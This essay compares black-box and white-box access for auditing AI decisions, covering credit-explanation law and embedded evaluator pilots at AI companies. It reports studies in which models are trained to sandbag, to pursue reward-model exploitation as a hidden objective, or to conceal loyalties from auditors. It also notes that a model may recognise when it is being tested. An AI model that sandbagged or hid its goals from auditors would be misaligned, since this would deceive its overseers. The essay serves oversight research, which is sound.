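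The case for white-box access is weaker for explanations of single decisions. Casper and colleagues say that black-box methods often fail to identify which inputs cause an output, and that white-box access helps by allowing gradient-based methods. But changing A on the lender's form and querying the model again shows how A affects the model's output for that applicant. The published comparisons of faithfulness also found no general advantage for gradient-based methods. The criticism applies better to black-box explanations in which a language model gives its own reasons.

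Cen and Alur compare four things that an owner could give an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model. Only the trained model shows how the system behaves, because the other three are compatible with many different models. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking procedure gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. An auditor who read the procedure could have questioned that choice, but would have needed the running system to find out how it affected people's feeds.

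Query access also has practical advantages:

- It does not require the owner to reveal the code, weights or training data.
- The auditor can test situations that have not yet occurred, including before release.
- The same test works on different models, so the auditor does not have to redesign it when the developer changes the architecture.
- Repeating it is easy. Asking every manager at a firm to assess the same set of job applications would take much longer, and the managers could hide their real preferences.

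The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and they recommend adding gray-box access or other information where necessary.

Cen and Alur say that a black-box audit is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. The guarantee holds only if the auditor is querying the deployed model and neither the owner nor the model treats the auditor's queries differently. An auditor who can only query the model cannot easily check these conditions.

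Cen and Alur start with query access and ask what further access a particular audit needs. They think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because an audit designed for many systems cannot be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues instead want access to rise with the level of scrutiny, partly because deeper access lets auditors design tests for a particular system. A city that checks hundreds of hiring tools has good reason to prefer standardized audits, but they are poorly suited to a single model whose rare failures could do great harm.

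### How the burden of proof affects the access needed

Cen and Alur propose deciding how much access is enough by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The test's starting assumption corresponds to a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 24. The firm is cleared if the law presumes equal treatment, because the auditor has not proved that a gap exists. It is not cleared if the law requires it to prove that the gap is below 5 points, because the data doesn't rule out a larger one.

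With the same selection rates and 1,000 applications from each group, the interval would be about 6 to 14, and the firm would fail under both rules. An auditor who can query the tool can reach 1,000 per group with invented applications, provided they resemble real ones, but an auditor with only past records may not have enough.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Under the city's 2023 rules, auditors have to use historical data and can use invented applications only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not say how to judge significance. An audit based only on records can compare selection rates but cannot use occlusion, which requires running the tool on altered applications.

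### Trials of auditors with different access

Anthropic tested the value of access in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, even if users would not want it. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

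This supports Casper and colleagues, but the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, which the fourth team lacked, so the result does not show how much each kind of access helped. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, which need activations, and searches of the training data, which do not. They also used carefully chosen prompts. Four teams and one model are too few to show how often auditors with only query access would fail.

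Later trials had more mixed results. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secret political loyalties, which the models do not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. White-box tools helped in some cases, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used another model to write varied prompts. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not make the agent more successful, so an auditor may gain little from deeper access without the skill to use it.

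*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could recognize models that deliberately performed below their ability, which is called sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Black-box tests failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Simple classifiers trained on activations showed more promise, but other behaviors that the first team had planted could cause errors. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which would cause false alarms.

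Queries can therefore work well if some prompt reveals the model's hidden behavior, but they work badly if its responses consistently conceal it. Researchers planted the behavior in all three trials, so the success rates may not apply to faults that arise by accident. The trials also concerned a model's general behavior and did not compare feature-attribution methods, so they do not show that an auditor with gradients would explain a loan refusal better than one with only queries.

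### What three kinds of auditor can do

The table shows the access that different auditors usually have and the methods it allows. In the questions, the lender has replaced its formula with a chatbot built on another company's language model.

| Auditor | Usual access | Methods | A question they can answer | A question they cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a customer account | Text, and log-probabilities for some models | Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, trained text explainers, the model's stated reasons | Does removing the sentence about income change the decision? | Which neurons or attention heads affected the decision? |
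| Regulator or court | Documents and records; sometimes queries, training data or weights, depending on its powers | Black-box methods if it can query; white-box methods if it has the weights; TRAK if it has the training data too | Does the lender's stated reason hold up when the application changes? | Which past loans led to this refusal, if it has no gradients and cannot retrain the model? |
| Evaluator inside a developer | Internal models, transcripts and written reasoning; activations and gradients if the agreement includes them | Black-box methods; white-box methods only with access to internals | Does the model write about being tested before it answers? | Why did the lender's chatbot refuse this applicant, if the lender keeps its instructions and the application to itself? |

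The evaluator at the developer may know the most about the model but still be unable to explain the refusal, because the explanation also depends on what the lender sent the model. An outsider with a customer account can query the developer's general chatbot, but it matches the lender's chatbot only if it has the same instructions and settings.

Most refused applicants fit none of these rows because they cannot query the model. They depend on what the law requires the lender to tell them.

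### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of certain high-risk systems. These include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the person gets no access to the model. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

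Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from August 2, 2026. Anyone relying on it should check the timetable for high-risk systems, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for those systems.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026, and the implementing regulation adopted that year lets it request weights too, which would allow white-box methods. The experts do not have to give an explanation to the people the model affects.

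The EU Court of Justice dealt with both kinds of duty in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be understandable, so a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

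That suggestion resembles a counterfactual. The lender could tell the refused applicant with A = 0 and B = C = 1 that A = 1 would have raised the score from 0.40 to 0.80. If a company says the necessary information is a trade secret, it has to give that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. This doesn't necessarily give the court or authority access to a working model.

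In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the decision. The lender can include the reasons in its notice or tell applicants that they may request them. The reasons must describe factors that the lender considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

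The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two averages are different reference inputs. The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

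The commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own score. The lender's formula has a bonus for having both A and B, so the lender first needs a way to divide it, such as Shapley values. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more and all eight versions of the form are equally common. For the refused applicant, the two references give these values:

| Reference | A | B | C | Difference explained |
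|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants, who all have A = B = 1 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| All applicants, with an average score of 0.50 | −0.175 | 0.075 | 0 | −0.10 |

A is the reason under both references, although the numbers differ. In other cases, the choice of reference could change how the reasons rank, so an auditor checking a refusal notice needs to know which reference the lender used.

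| Law | Does it require an explanation? | Does it require access? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for the affected person | No |
| AI Act, Article 92 | No | Yes, for the European Commission |
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes, for the affected person | Disputed information goes to a court or authority |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes, as specific reasons for a refusal | No |

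None of the explanation rules in the table requires a specific method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients. A lender can meet them with black-box methods even if it has the model's weights.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The developers of the largest models have recently started to give outside evaluators access that no law requires. Until then, evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is insufficient because a model can do harm inside the company before its release, many risks depend on the company's own controls, and a model may recognize that it is being tested.

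In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access included the models' raw chains of thought, which are the full text of their reasoning.

In October, Anthropic let six METR employees work in its offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says this should narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. But the comparison with Anthropic's teams does not establish whether the evaluators can compute gradients or record activations, because permissions may differ between employees.

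OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability, in November. The published terms of two of them show how the access can vary:

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read raw chains of thought, transcripts of earlier tests and safety documents.
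- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. It will look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, during training, testing and internal use.

Transluce's terms do not mention gradients, activations or weights. Raw chains of thought are text, so seeing them does not allow white-box methods. The terms allow Transluce to use some of its own tools and to request more access, though OpenAI can refuse.

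Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements but says they do not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The access is still far deeper than a customer's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund their work.

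### Who can redact the results

Developers keep some control over publication in these arrangements. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and that Anthropic decides what falls within those categories. OpenAI can request that Transluce remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

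METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In the pilot earlier that year, by contrast, METR reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

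METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Transluce has a similar right, and plans to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused. These disclosures help readers judge how limited an investigation was, but readers cannot check the missing evidence. Even a small redaction, such as removing the prompt or the reference input, can matter for a feature attribution.

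GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), whose authors include Casper, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising concerns. It focuses on how companies monitor and restrict their internal AI agents and on whether their models are aligned. Explaining individual decisions to the people they affect is a separate task, and access arranged for one task may not suit the other.

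### White-box methods without handing over the weights

Developers often object that auditors with white-box access could leak the model. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this risk. Auditors can work in a secure environment on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, or the developer can offer de facto white-box access by running the auditors' computations on its own servers.

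For the remote option, the developer could give the auditor a mock model and mock data. An auditor who wants to use Integrated Gradients would write and test the code on these, then submit it to run on the real model. The server would calculate the gradients and return a score for each part of the input. The auditor could use Grad-CAM, activation patching or LRP in the same way if the real model is of a suitable type. The auditor would also need proof that the server had used the deployed model, such as a commitment to its weights.

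Some results can reveal a model's weights even if the weights never leave the server. If an interface returns a neuron's activation, 2, and the product of that activation and a weight, 0.6, the auditor can divide the two to find that the weight is 0.3. Casper and colleagues warn that someone with enough of these products could reconstruct the model. LRP uses them in every layer, so a cautious developer could run the whole calculation on the server and return only the final scores.

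Developers and auditors will sometimes disagree about which results are safe to release. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the developer can object to a request and someone else decides. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides, but Transluce can take a disagreement to the company's executives and then to the safety committee.
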